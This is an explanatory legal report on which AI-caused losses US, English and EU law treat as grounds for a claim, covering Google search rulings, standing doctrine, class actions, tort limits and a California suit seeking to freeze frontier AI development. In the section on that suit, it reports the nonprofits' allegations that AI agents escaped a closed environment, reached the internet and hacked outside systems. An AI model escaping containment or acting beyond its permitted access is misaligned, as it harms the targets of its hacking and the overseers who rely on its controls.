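# Which harms caused by AI the law recognizes, and which it leaves out

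## What it takes for a harm to count in law

A cognizable harm is a loss that a court or an agency may treat as a ground for a legal claim. Many of the losses that artificial intelligence (AI) causes are not cognizable. For example, someone who loses customers to a chatbot will usually have no claim, but someone who is hospitalized because they followed a chatbot's bad medical advice may have a strong one. Whether a loss counts depends on the body of law, on the claimant (the person, company, organization or government that brings the claim) and to some extent on the country. Most of the rules involved are much older than AI.

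In March 2026, two newspaper publishers came up against the limits of what the law counts as harm. Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi had sued Google, partly over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the links in search results. The publishers argued that readers who get the gist of a story from the summary often don't click through to it, so the newspaper loses the visit and the advertising money it would bring. A publisher can keep its stories out of the summaries only by accepting a lower place in the results, and the publishers say Google supplies 95% of the visits that news sites get from search engines.

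In *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia took the publishers' factual allegations as true, as a judge must at that early stage. While setting out their case, he wrote that Google's free use of their stories "self-evidently benefits Google and harms online news sites". He still dismissed the suit, because the publishers had lost money as publishers of news, whereas they accused Google of stifling competition among search engines.

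Six months later Mehta dismissed similar suits by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. The same pattern appears outside AI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that another federal judge, in the same month as the Helena ruling, dismissed a suit by the social media company X against advertisers who had left it. X may well have lost revenue, but it had not shown that the loss came from a violation of competition law.

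### Loss and legal injury

Lawyers call a loss that supports no legal claim *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal wrong. A loss is any way of ending up worse off. A claim requires a legal injury, which is the violation of a right or interest that the law protects.

The standard illustration is an English case from 1410. Two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a third, who had opened a rival school in the town and forced them to cut their fees from about 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court held that they had no claim, although nobody doubted that they had lost money. One of the judges compared them to a mill owner who loses some trade when a neighbor builds a second mill, but who never had a right to keep that trade.

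Mehta reasoned similarly in the Chegg and Penske cases. The companies described a bargain in which they let Google use their pages and Google sent them readers. Mehta found that they had only expected the readers to come, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

Conversely, a legal injury can exist with little or no loss. In the United States, an author who registered a book in time can collect damages set by statute from someone who copied it unlawfully, without proving any lost sales. Countries also disagree about which interests deserve protection. The German civil code lists them (life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights), whereas the French code starts from a general duty to repair damage caused by one's fault. A loss of income can therefore be a legal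 injury in one country but not in another.

### Five tests

A loss must pass five tests to support a successful claim. The tests summarize requirements that different bodies of law express in different words, and no statute sets them out in quite this form.

1. A recognized kind of loss. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify almost everywhere. Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property, often doesn't.
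2. A claimant entitled to sue. The claimant needs standing, a sufficient stake of its own in the dispute. Some laws narrow the circle further, as US competition law does for private claimants.
3. A causal link to the defendant. The loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the chain of events between them is not too long or too strange.
4. Conduct that the law treats as wrong. This may be deception, unlicensed copying or the exclusion of rivals. In accident cases it is usually carelessness toward someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to injure them. Strict liability relaxes the test: the defendant pays for the harm it caused, careful or not.
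5. A remedy that a court can give. In practice this means money, or an order telling the defendant to do something or to stop.

In a hypothetical case, an online pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer, Ana, that she can safely combine two medicines. She takes both and spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding. Her injury and the resulting medical bills and lost wages are kinds of loss the law recognizes. If she had learned of the mistake before taking either medicine, she would have suffered only a fright, which few courts would compensate. Ana is also the right claimant because the harm happened to her, unlike a neighbor who reads about her case and wants the chatbot switched off.

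Causation is harder to prove. Ana must show that the combination caused the bleeding, and that she would not have taken it without the chatbot's advice. The second point is hard to show if her own doctor had told her the same thing that morning. She might be able to show wrongful conduct if she finds that the pharmacy never checked the chatbot's answers against a standard list of drug interactions. If the pharmacy did check them with reasonable care, a claim for carelessness probably fails. She might then be able to rely on strict liability instead, depending partly on whether the courts in her state treat software as a product.

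The remedy is the easy part, because a court can order the pharmacy to pay her. It can't order every other pharmacy in the country to stop using its chatbot, because those companies are not parties to her case. And the order to pay is worth little if the pharmacy is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages.

Daniel, a pharmacist, used to sell advice by telephone, but his callers have all moved to the chatbot. He loses $60,000 a year, which may well be more than Ana's week in hospital cost her. He can document the loss and trace it to the chatbot, and a court could easily calculate damages. His claim still fails, because offering the public a cheaper service is not wrongful conduct and income that goes to a fair competitor is not a recognized loss. Daniel's case is an example of displacement, which means losing work, customers or income because AI now supplies what a person or firm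 used to sell. A more accurate chatbot would prevent injuries like Ana's but would probably make Daniel's loss worse.

### Four bodies of law and who enforces them

Most of the harms in this report fall under four bodies of law, each of which applies the tests for its own purpose. Tort law compensates people for wrongful injuries other than broken contracts, and private claimants bring nearly all the suits. Copyright law gives authors, and anyone who acquires their rights, control over the copying of their works for a limited time. The owners enforce it themselves, and prosecutors act only against deliberate piracy. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, protects rivalry between firms. In the United States, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private claimants can all sue under it. Consumer-protection law guards buyers against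 deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC and state attorneys general do much of the enforcement, though many state statutes also let consumers sue.

Claimants whose loss fits badly under one body of law often try another. Columbia Journalism Review presented Penske's competition suit as an example, coming after two federal judges ruled in June 2025 against authors who had sued AI companies over copyright. In a competition case, the claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct harmed competition, whereas a copyright case depends on whether the defendant used protected work lawfully. Mehta's decision on Chegg and Penske therefore leaves the copyright question open, as Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*.

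Who sues can matter as much as which law they sue under. In 2024, before any of the publishers' suits failed, Mehta found that Google was unlawfully maintaining a monopoly in search. The claimants in that case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), were the federal government and groups of states. The Helena publishers cited the case heavily, but their suit still failed. A private claimant in a US competition case must show antitrust injury, which is a loss that flows from the reduction in competition itself, rather than one that merely has some causal connection to the violation. A government that sues to stop a violation doesn't have to show that it has lost anything.

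Public enforcement can reach conduct that private claimants can't challenge, but it doesn't necessarily help the people who lost out. The government asked Judge Mehta for orders that would open up the search market, and he didn't grant all of them. Google kept its Chrome browser and its Android software (Fortune, 2025). None of his orders compensates a newspaper for lost readers. Officials also choose which cases to bring, and a business with a real grievance can't make them pursue it.

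### Unrecognized harm and unproven harm

A claimant can lose a case because the law does not treat the loss as a ground for a claim, or because the claimant can't produce the evidence. People often confuse the two. For example, a summary line in *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the judge as saying that the Helena publishers "could not prove harm", although their case never reached the stage of proof.

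A US civil suit normally begins with a complaint, which the defendant can immediately ask the judge to dismiss. The judge then assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, begins only if the suit survives. The parties argue over what the evidence proves after that. Because discovery is expensive in competition cases, judges allow it only if the complaint is plausible and reasonably specific.

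The Helena publishers' claims about the search market failed because they had suffered the wrong kind of loss in the wrong market, and better evidence of the same loss would not have changed that. Their claim that Google had a monopoly in online news failed for a reason closer to a lack of evidence. They put Google's share at 66% by counting every visit to Google and YouTube, for whatever purpose, as a visit to a news site, an inference Mehta called "utterly fanciful". Publishers with better figures might at least get past that objection.

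If Chegg's suit had survived, it could have been hard to prove that Google caused the company's losses. eWeek's *Chegg Files Seminal Antitrust Lawsuit About Google's AI Overviews Feature* quotes Chegg's chief executive as saying that the company would not have needed to review its strategic alternatives if Google hadn't launched AI Overviews. Chegg's shares lost a third of their value after it sued, Fortune (2025) reported, so investors evidently thought the company was in trouble. But Chegg had told investors in 2023, a year before AI Overviews reached the American public, that ChatGPT was slowing its growth. A court would have had to work out how many of the students Chegg lost went to Google's summaries and how many to ChatGPT.

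The distinction matters because the two problems need different solutions. Record-keeping duties, access to a company's internal data, or a rule that makes the defendant disprove causation can help someone whose claim is hard to prove. They would not help Daniel, because he could prove everything and still lose.

### Why the law has limits at all

Courts leave some losses uncompensated partly because they fear unlimited liability. The best-known statement of this fear is in *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case of 1931 in which a lender had relied on a careless audit of a company that then collapsed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for carelessness alone, because that would expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The worry has some force for AI, since one model may answer questions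 for hundreds of millions of people and repeat the same mistake to many of them. But large liability is not necessarily indeterminate. A developer that can count its users and estimate its error rate can roughly predict its liability and insure against some of it. A limit based only on the size of the liability would most protect the companies whose mistakes reach the most people.

The law also leaves some harms out to protect the freedom to compete and to speak, and for displacement this is probably the weightiest reason. Almost every improvement in a product costs some other seller money, and if each of those sellers could sue, hardly anyone could afford to improve anything. The law protects speech in a similar way. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a church had picketed a military funeral, and the dead man's father won a multimillion-dollar award at trial. An appeals court overturned the award,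 and the US Supreme Court agreed. The justices did not doubt the father's pain, but they held that the First Amendment protected the picketers' speech on public issues.

It is less clear how far the argument from competition extends when a company uses its rivals' work to build the better product. Mehta ruled for Google in the Penske case, but Digital Content Next reports that he said at a hearing that Google had improved its search "on the backs of the publishers" and that it "all seems really unfair". Digital Content Next is a trade body for publishers and so an interested party.

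Mehta's written decision also relies on the division of work between courts and legislatures. According to Abu-Fadel, he wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to creators whose work Google reuses without paying, but that competition law can't stand in for lawmakers' power to deal with the economic harm that innovation may cause. The division also has a practical basis, since a judge sees two parties and the evidence they choose to present, and can't levy a tax or set up a retraining program. A legislature can do both, and it answers to voters for the result.

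The argument is strongest where a court is applying a statute, as Mehta was. It is weaker in tort, where judges made most of the rules and have changed them before. California's Supreme Court, for example, adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963 without waiting for the state legislature. Leaving a harm to lawmakers also does not guarantee that they will act. Mehta said Congress had the power to act but took no position on whether it should.

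## Who may sue over small, shared or future harm

Ana, the pharmacy's customer, could sue because she ended up in hospital. Finding a claimant is harder when a harm has not happened yet, or when it falls on so many people that none has lost much. The US federal courts have some of the strictest rules on who may sue. These rules come from the Constitution, so Congress can't relax them by passing a law.

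### The federal rule on injury

Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads this to require every claimant to have standing, and judges still use the test from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The claimant must have an injury that is concrete (it really exists, though it need not be physical or financial), particular (it affects the claimant personally) and actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged a rule that they thought would endanger wildlife abroad. Two of their members had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to go back "some day". The Court held that these members faced no imminent injury because they had no definite travel plans.

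*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made imminence harder to show. In 2008 Congress had widened the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued the same day, because they regularly spoke to people whom the government was likely to target. An appeals court let the suit proceed, finding a reasonable likelihood that the government would intercept their conversations at some point. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the claimants' theory depended on five things happening. The government would have to target their contacts, use the new power rather than an older one, get approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and catch conversations that included the claimants.

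The claimants also had a present loss, since some had paid to fly abroad to talk in person rather than by telephone. Alito replied that people "cannot manufacture standing merely by inflicting harm on themselves" when the harm they fear is hypothetical. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions were at least as likely as most future events we predict using common sense. The majority also conceded in a footnote that the Court had required only a "substantial risk" of harm in some earlier cases, and in 2014 the Court confirmed that a claimant can rely on either standard.

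The question in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) was whether an injury was concrete. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders a service that checked applicants against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing one of these alerts, so his wife had to buy the car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, under a federal law that lets consumers collect $100 to $1,000 each for a willful violation without proving a loss. A jury awarded them more than $60 million in total, but an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

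The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 could recover for the false alerts. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to other businesses, and the majority thought their injury was close enough to defamation, which courts have compensated for centuries. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files but no proof that TransUnion had sent it to anyone during the seven months the case covered. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to the target of an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. They argued that TransUnion might have sent the alert at any time. Kavanaugh accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent the harm, but held that the risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages in federal court.

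The Court had been more generous in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the leading claimant was a state. The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts challenged the refusal because the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimeters over the twentieth century and was eroding the coast, much of which the state owned. The agency objected that climate change affects everyone and that American cars contribute only a little to it. The majority held that a widely shared harm can still injure each person who shares it, and that a rule that slowed warming slightly would be a sufficient remedy. It also gave the state "special solicitude", both because Massachusetts had surrendered some powers when it joined the union, so it can't negotiate an emissions treaty or force its neighbors to cut pollution, and because Congress had given it a right to challenge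 the agency.

The special position of states may be weakening as well. In 2023 the Court ruled that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in that case that lower courts leave special solicitude "on the shelf".

### An AI risk that has not materialized

Executives at AI companies have warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports in its headline that lawyers say "Not So Fast" to the idea of suing before that happens.

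Suppose a resident of Ohio asks a federal court to stop a company from training its next model, because the model might help a terrorist release an engineered virus. Before the resident is harmed, the company must finish the model, the model must be good enough at biology to help, its safeguards must fail, someone must want to use it this way and succeed, and the outbreak must reach Ohio. That chain is as long as the one in *Clapper*, and much of it depends on strangers' decisions, which the *Clapper* majority was particularly unwilling to guess at.

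The Ohioan would do better to argue that the risk is substantial, because the Supreme Court has never said how large a risk must be. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of a nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so a few would probably get it.

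Some AI executives' estimates are far higher. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But his figure is a personal judgment about something without precedent, whereas scientists could calculate the cancer risk from measurements of ozone, ultraviolet light and disease. It also doesn't show how much any one model adds to the danger. A judge could reasonably treat it as speculation, especially since the pesticide case came before *Clapper*.

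The fact that a catastrophe would hurt everybody is not a major obstacle to suing over it. Federal courts turn away people whose only interest is the one every citizen has in seeing the law obeyed, but dying in a pandemic is a personal injury, however many other people die. The remedy is a bigger problem, because an order against one developer leaves its competitors free to build the same thing. *Massachusetts v. EPA* helps a little, since the Supreme Court accepted a remedy that would only partly reduce the risk. But the claimants in that case were enforcing a statute against an agency, and Congress has passed no comparable law on AI.

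If an AI agent had already broken into a state's computers, the state would have an actual injury, but it still might not get a court order that covers future models. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages but not for a ban on most chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again.

### Fifty million losses of two dollars

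Some harms that have already happened produce no lawsuit because each victim has lost so little. The federal judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." Suppose a chatbot company breaks its contracts by overcharging 50 million subscribers $2 each, gaining $100 million. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, a subscriber who sues alone and wins ends up $4,998 worse off than one who does nothing. In practice, nobody sues and the company keeps the money.

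A class action can make small claims worth bringing by spreading the cost across many people. One subscriber sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, if a judge finds that their claims have enough in common and that the subscriber and the lawyers will represent the others properly. When the suit is for money, class members are included unless they opt out. A class action costs much more than an ordinary suit, but even $5 million comes to 10 cents per subscriber. The lawyers usually pay the costs up front in return for a share of the award. If they take 25%, costs included, $75 million remains, or $1.50 per subscriber.

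Most people never collect their share of a class action settlement. In 2019 the FTC found that in the median consumer settlement that required people to submit a claim, only 9% did. Class actions are therefore better at deterring companies than at compensating customers, as long as the unclaimed money doesn't go back to the company. Many companies also avoid class actions by using their terms of service to require customers to go to private arbitration one by one. Federal law has generally allowed this since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute about $30 of sales tax on a supposedly free phone.

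Statutory damages, which a statute sets in advance, make each claim larger. If a statute gave each subscriber $500, someone suing alone would still lose money on a suit that cost $5,000, unless the statute also made the company pay a winning claimant's legal fees, as several American consumer laws do. If the whole class won, the company would owe $25 billion, 250 times what the subscribers lost. A company facing such a sum may settle even a weak claim, which is the main argument against combining class actions with statutory damages.

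Where the fixed sum is large, some claimants prefer to sue without a class. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a copyright class action by authors and publishers. Another group of writers then sued several AI companies without forming a class. Levy, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, reports that they did not want to settle "for pennies on the dollar", since a jury can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The class settlement pays about 2% of that maximum, but the writers who sued separately must prove their case to get anything.

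None of this helps people whose loss the law does not recognize. If 50 million households each paid $2 more for electricity because data centers had pushed up demand, together they would lose $100 million, the same as the subscribers. But buying a lot of electricity is lawful, so no household would have a claim against the data centers. A class action only combines claims that its members already have, so the households could not use one to recover their loss.

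A legislature could make the conduct unlawful and set a fixed payment for it. Under *TransUnion*, each person seeking that payment in federal court must still have a concrete injury. The households could probably show one, because even a $2 loss is a financial injury. But if a company merely broke a rule about how it labels its data, and nobody was worse off, federal courts would have no power to award the payment, even if Congress had promised $500 to every person in the file.

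The law can also recognize a loss that is small and unusual. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit accusing the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, which allegedly made their subscriptions less valuable. That loss would be hard to price because it is the difference between the chatbot people got and a better one that never appeared. But US competition law treats buyers' loss as a ground for a claim when sellers agree not to compete and buyers get less for their money. Subscribers can therefore show a recognized harm more easily than people who fear that AI will kill them.

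### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits sued because they thought AI development was much too fast. They want the judge to forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best one on the day of the suit, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. They also want an order that stops the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

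The nonprofits begin Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* with harm that they say has already happened. According to them, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI found out days later. They also say that agents from various developers tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

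They then turn to possible future harm, relying heavily on the companies' own statements. Besides Amodei's estimate, they cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name covers nearly any unlawful or unfair business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

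- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public holds in common. When Bot Mutiny published its account the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

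The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten, ABC News reports. That expense is the injury they claim for themselves, and none of them claims to be the company that the agents hacked. EconoTimes specifically mentions the Irreplaceable Education Fund as having diverted resources.

### When an organization's spending counts as an injury

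The nonprofits need such an expense because of Proposition 64, a ballot measure that California's voters passed in 2004. Before then, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by sending demands to small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, over trivial violations that had hurt none of their clients. Proposition 64 restricts private suits to those who have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice, though the amount can be tiny. In 2011 the state's supreme court let customers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because the customers said they would not otherwise have bought them.

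In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the same court decided that an organization's staff time can count as a loss that lets it sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy that pressed doctors to stop referring patients to providers outside its network, and it allegedly expelled some who continued. The association, which represents doctors, spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising its members. Two lower courts held that this was just part of the association's normal work. The supreme court disagreed because the association had paid for those hours and its staff would otherwise have spent them on something else.

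Any campaign group can spend money on a practice it dislikes, so the court set limits. The organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971 and should have little trouble meeting the first requirement. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to make AI safer, so the companies can challenge its claim by asking what else it would have spent the money on. However, a request for an injunction can normally proceed with one qualified claimant, and the groups seem to have a reasonable chance of providing one.

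They would probably fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. Those groups too had diverted money from other priorities to studies, petitions and public campaigns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing, because an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's actions.

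The groups had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which let a housing charity sue a landlord for lying to Black apartment seekers about vacancies. The justices called *Havens* an unusual case. The landlord's lies had directly disrupted the charity's counseling service, much as a supplier injures a shop by selling it defective goods. A nonprofit might fit that description if an AI agent hacked its computers, but probably not if it reassigned its staff to campaign about AI.

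The nonprofits' choice of a state court matters because Article III does not bind state courts. If the companies moved the case to federal court and that court found that the nonprofits lacked standing, it would normally send the case back to San Francisco. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in his *TransUnion* dissent that companies might come to regret a ruling that lets only state courts hear some claims.

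Even if the nonprofits have standing, they must persuade the judge that developing a more capable model is unlawful or unfair, and that a court should stop it. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the case for this order is much harder. One reason Hetzscholdt gives is that the nonprofits tend to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. People fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly. The hacking incidents may well support a narrower order about how the companies test and contain their agents, but a ban on every stronger model requires a judgment about future risk. The money the nonprofits spent is not evidence of how large that risk is. Winning would also not compensate anyone the agents have already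 harmed, because private claimants under this law can get injunctions and the return of money but not damages.

Public officials can avoid the problem of standing. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, its Attorney General relied on a statutory power to enforce the state's consumer law in the public interest.

### Europe's wider idea of damage

The European Union's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress, as well as for financial loss. In the leading case, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2023, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a far-right party, and he asked for €1,000. The postal service had not passed the guess on to anyone, so he was in the same position as the 6,332 people who got nothing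 in *TransUnion*. The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to money, but that a person who proves actual distress can recover compensation for it, however minor.

The EU's Court of Justice went further later in 2023, in a case about hackers who stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It ruled that a person's fear that criminals will misuse their data can itself count as damage, if a national court finds the fear well founded. In 2024 the court explained that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. In that case, an electronics shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person but got it back within half an hour, and nobody seemed to have read it.

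In a 2024 case about data that strangers had harvested from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of one's data. Few people would sue alone for that amount. The EU lets certain organizations sue on consumers' behalf. Under a directive that has applied since June 2023, each member state designates "qualified entities", mostly consumer associations, that can ask a court to stop an illegal practice or award compensation. An entity that only wants the practice stopped does not have to prove that any consumer has lost anything or that the company was careless. The directive also covers breaches that "may harm" consumers, so the entity can sue before anyone is harmed.

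An organization like Public Citizen could therefore sue in Europe without counting its staff's hours if a member state had designated it, but only to enforce the EU laws on the directive's list. These include the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A qualified entity might try to enforce that duty against a developer that had neglected it. It could not use the directive to ban more capable models as such, because the AI Act does not prohibit them.

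## Tort law: which losses can be compensated

A claimant with standing must also have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. Tort law compensates bodily injury and death most readily, then property damage, emotional distress and pure economic loss, in that order. For example, a person who loses a finger because of a company's carelessness can usually recover compensation more easily than one who loses a business.

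### The four kinds of loss

Courts normally presume that people and companies owe a duty of care not to physically injure others, and a defendant who wants an exception has to justify it. An injured person can recover compensation for medical bills, lost earnings and pain. If the person dies, close relatives can sue for wrongful death.

Courts treat damage to property in much the same way, but an AI system is more likely to damage data than objects. If an AI coding agent deletes a firm's customer database, the disk still works, and American courts have disagreed about whether losing data in this way counts as property damage. A court that decides it doesn't will treat the firm's loss as purely economic.

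Damages for emotional distress are easy to recover as part of a claim for physical injury but hard to recover alone. In 1989 California's Supreme Court rejected a claim by a mother who had rushed to the scene of an accident and found her son unconscious in the road, because she had not seen the car hit him. In 1977 it had refused to let children sue over the loss of a disabled parent's companionship. As Justice Cuéllar explained in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court feared that the disabled person's own parents, siblings, friends and colleagues could then make similar claims.

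### Why lost money alone is rarely enough

The gas leak case is about pure economic loss. In October 2015 an underground gas storage site run by the Southern California Gas Company began to leak near Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles. The company took four months to stop the leak, which released about 100,000 tons of gas. Residents reported headaches and breathing problems, and about 15,000 people moved out temporarily.

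Local businesses lost many of their customers. Enrollment at a taekwondo school collapsed, and a building contractor lost a quarter of his work. The businesses sued the gas company for negligence on behalf of every firm within five miles of the site. None of the named claimants said that the gas had injured their staff or damaged their property.

The trial judge let the suit proceed, reasoning that companies take too few precautions if they don't bear the full cost of their accidents. An appeals court disagreed, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the businesses. Cuéllar did not dispute that such losses are foreseeable, but he objected that foreseeability sets almost no limit on them. A restaurant that loses its customers buys less food, so its supplier loses money too and needs fewer drivers. A court would have to stop somewhere along that chain, and also explain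 why a shop five miles from the leak can recover when one slightly farther away can't.

California makes an exception when the defendant and the claimant have a "special relationship", which usually means the defendant was doing a job intended to benefit the claimant. A woman who lost an inheritance because a notary made a mistake in preparing a will could sue the notary. A restaurant could sue a builder who finished its renovation late, even though the landlord had hired the builder. But investors who relied on a careless audit could not sue the auditor for negligence, because the auditor had done the work for the audited company. The gas company had no special relationship with the taekwondo school.

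The court left room for the legislature to do better. Public Justice's *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* says the opinion "seemed to drip with regret". Public Justice is a legal advocacy group that generally sides with claimants, but Cuéllar did acknowledge how badly the leak had allegedly hurt the local economy. The gas company later agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle residents' claims, which gave it some reason to be more careful in future, but the businesses' losses added nothing to that incentive.

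### An AI outage that costs thousands of firms money

Suppose 20,000 small firms use the same AI system to take orders and schedule deliveries. The company that runs it installs an update without testing it properly, and the system goes down for a day. The firms lose an average of $3,000 each, or $60 million in total.

The firms have contracts with the AI company, so a court would probably limit them to contract claims. Business software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes to the fees the customer has paid, and often offer only a credit for downtime. A firm that pays $200 a month might get about $7 back for a day's outage. A trucking company that lost a day's work because those firms had nothing to ship has no contract with the AI company, and its claim would probably fail for the same reason as the taekwondo school's.

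The result changes if the outage also damages something. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), an English case, workmen carelessly cut a cable and left a metal factory without electricity for over 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that batch. It got nothing for the £1,767 of profit it would have made on four more batches that it couldn't melt without power. Likewise, if the AI system also controlled a bakery's freezers, the bakery could claim the value of the thawed food but probably not of the orders it missed.

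Much the same rule applies to errors, which can cost as much as an outage. If the system keeps running but quotes prices that are 10% too low, the firms have still lost only money. They might have a stronger claim if the AI company lied about how it had tested the update, because fraud is a separate tort that allows recovery of lost money.

A large customer may find other ways around its contract, though few firms that lose $3,000 could afford to argue for them in court. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled some 7,000 flights and put its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a tort, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the suit proceed, including claims of gross negligence and trespass on Delta's computers.

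### The suits over chatbots

The best-known tort suits against AI companies concern deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized his mother's account. She said that within a couple of months he was addicted to the app, had withdrawn from his family and had quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots.

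His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after running the company. She claimed wrongful death, a defective product, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and a breach of Florida's consumer law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim but let other claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

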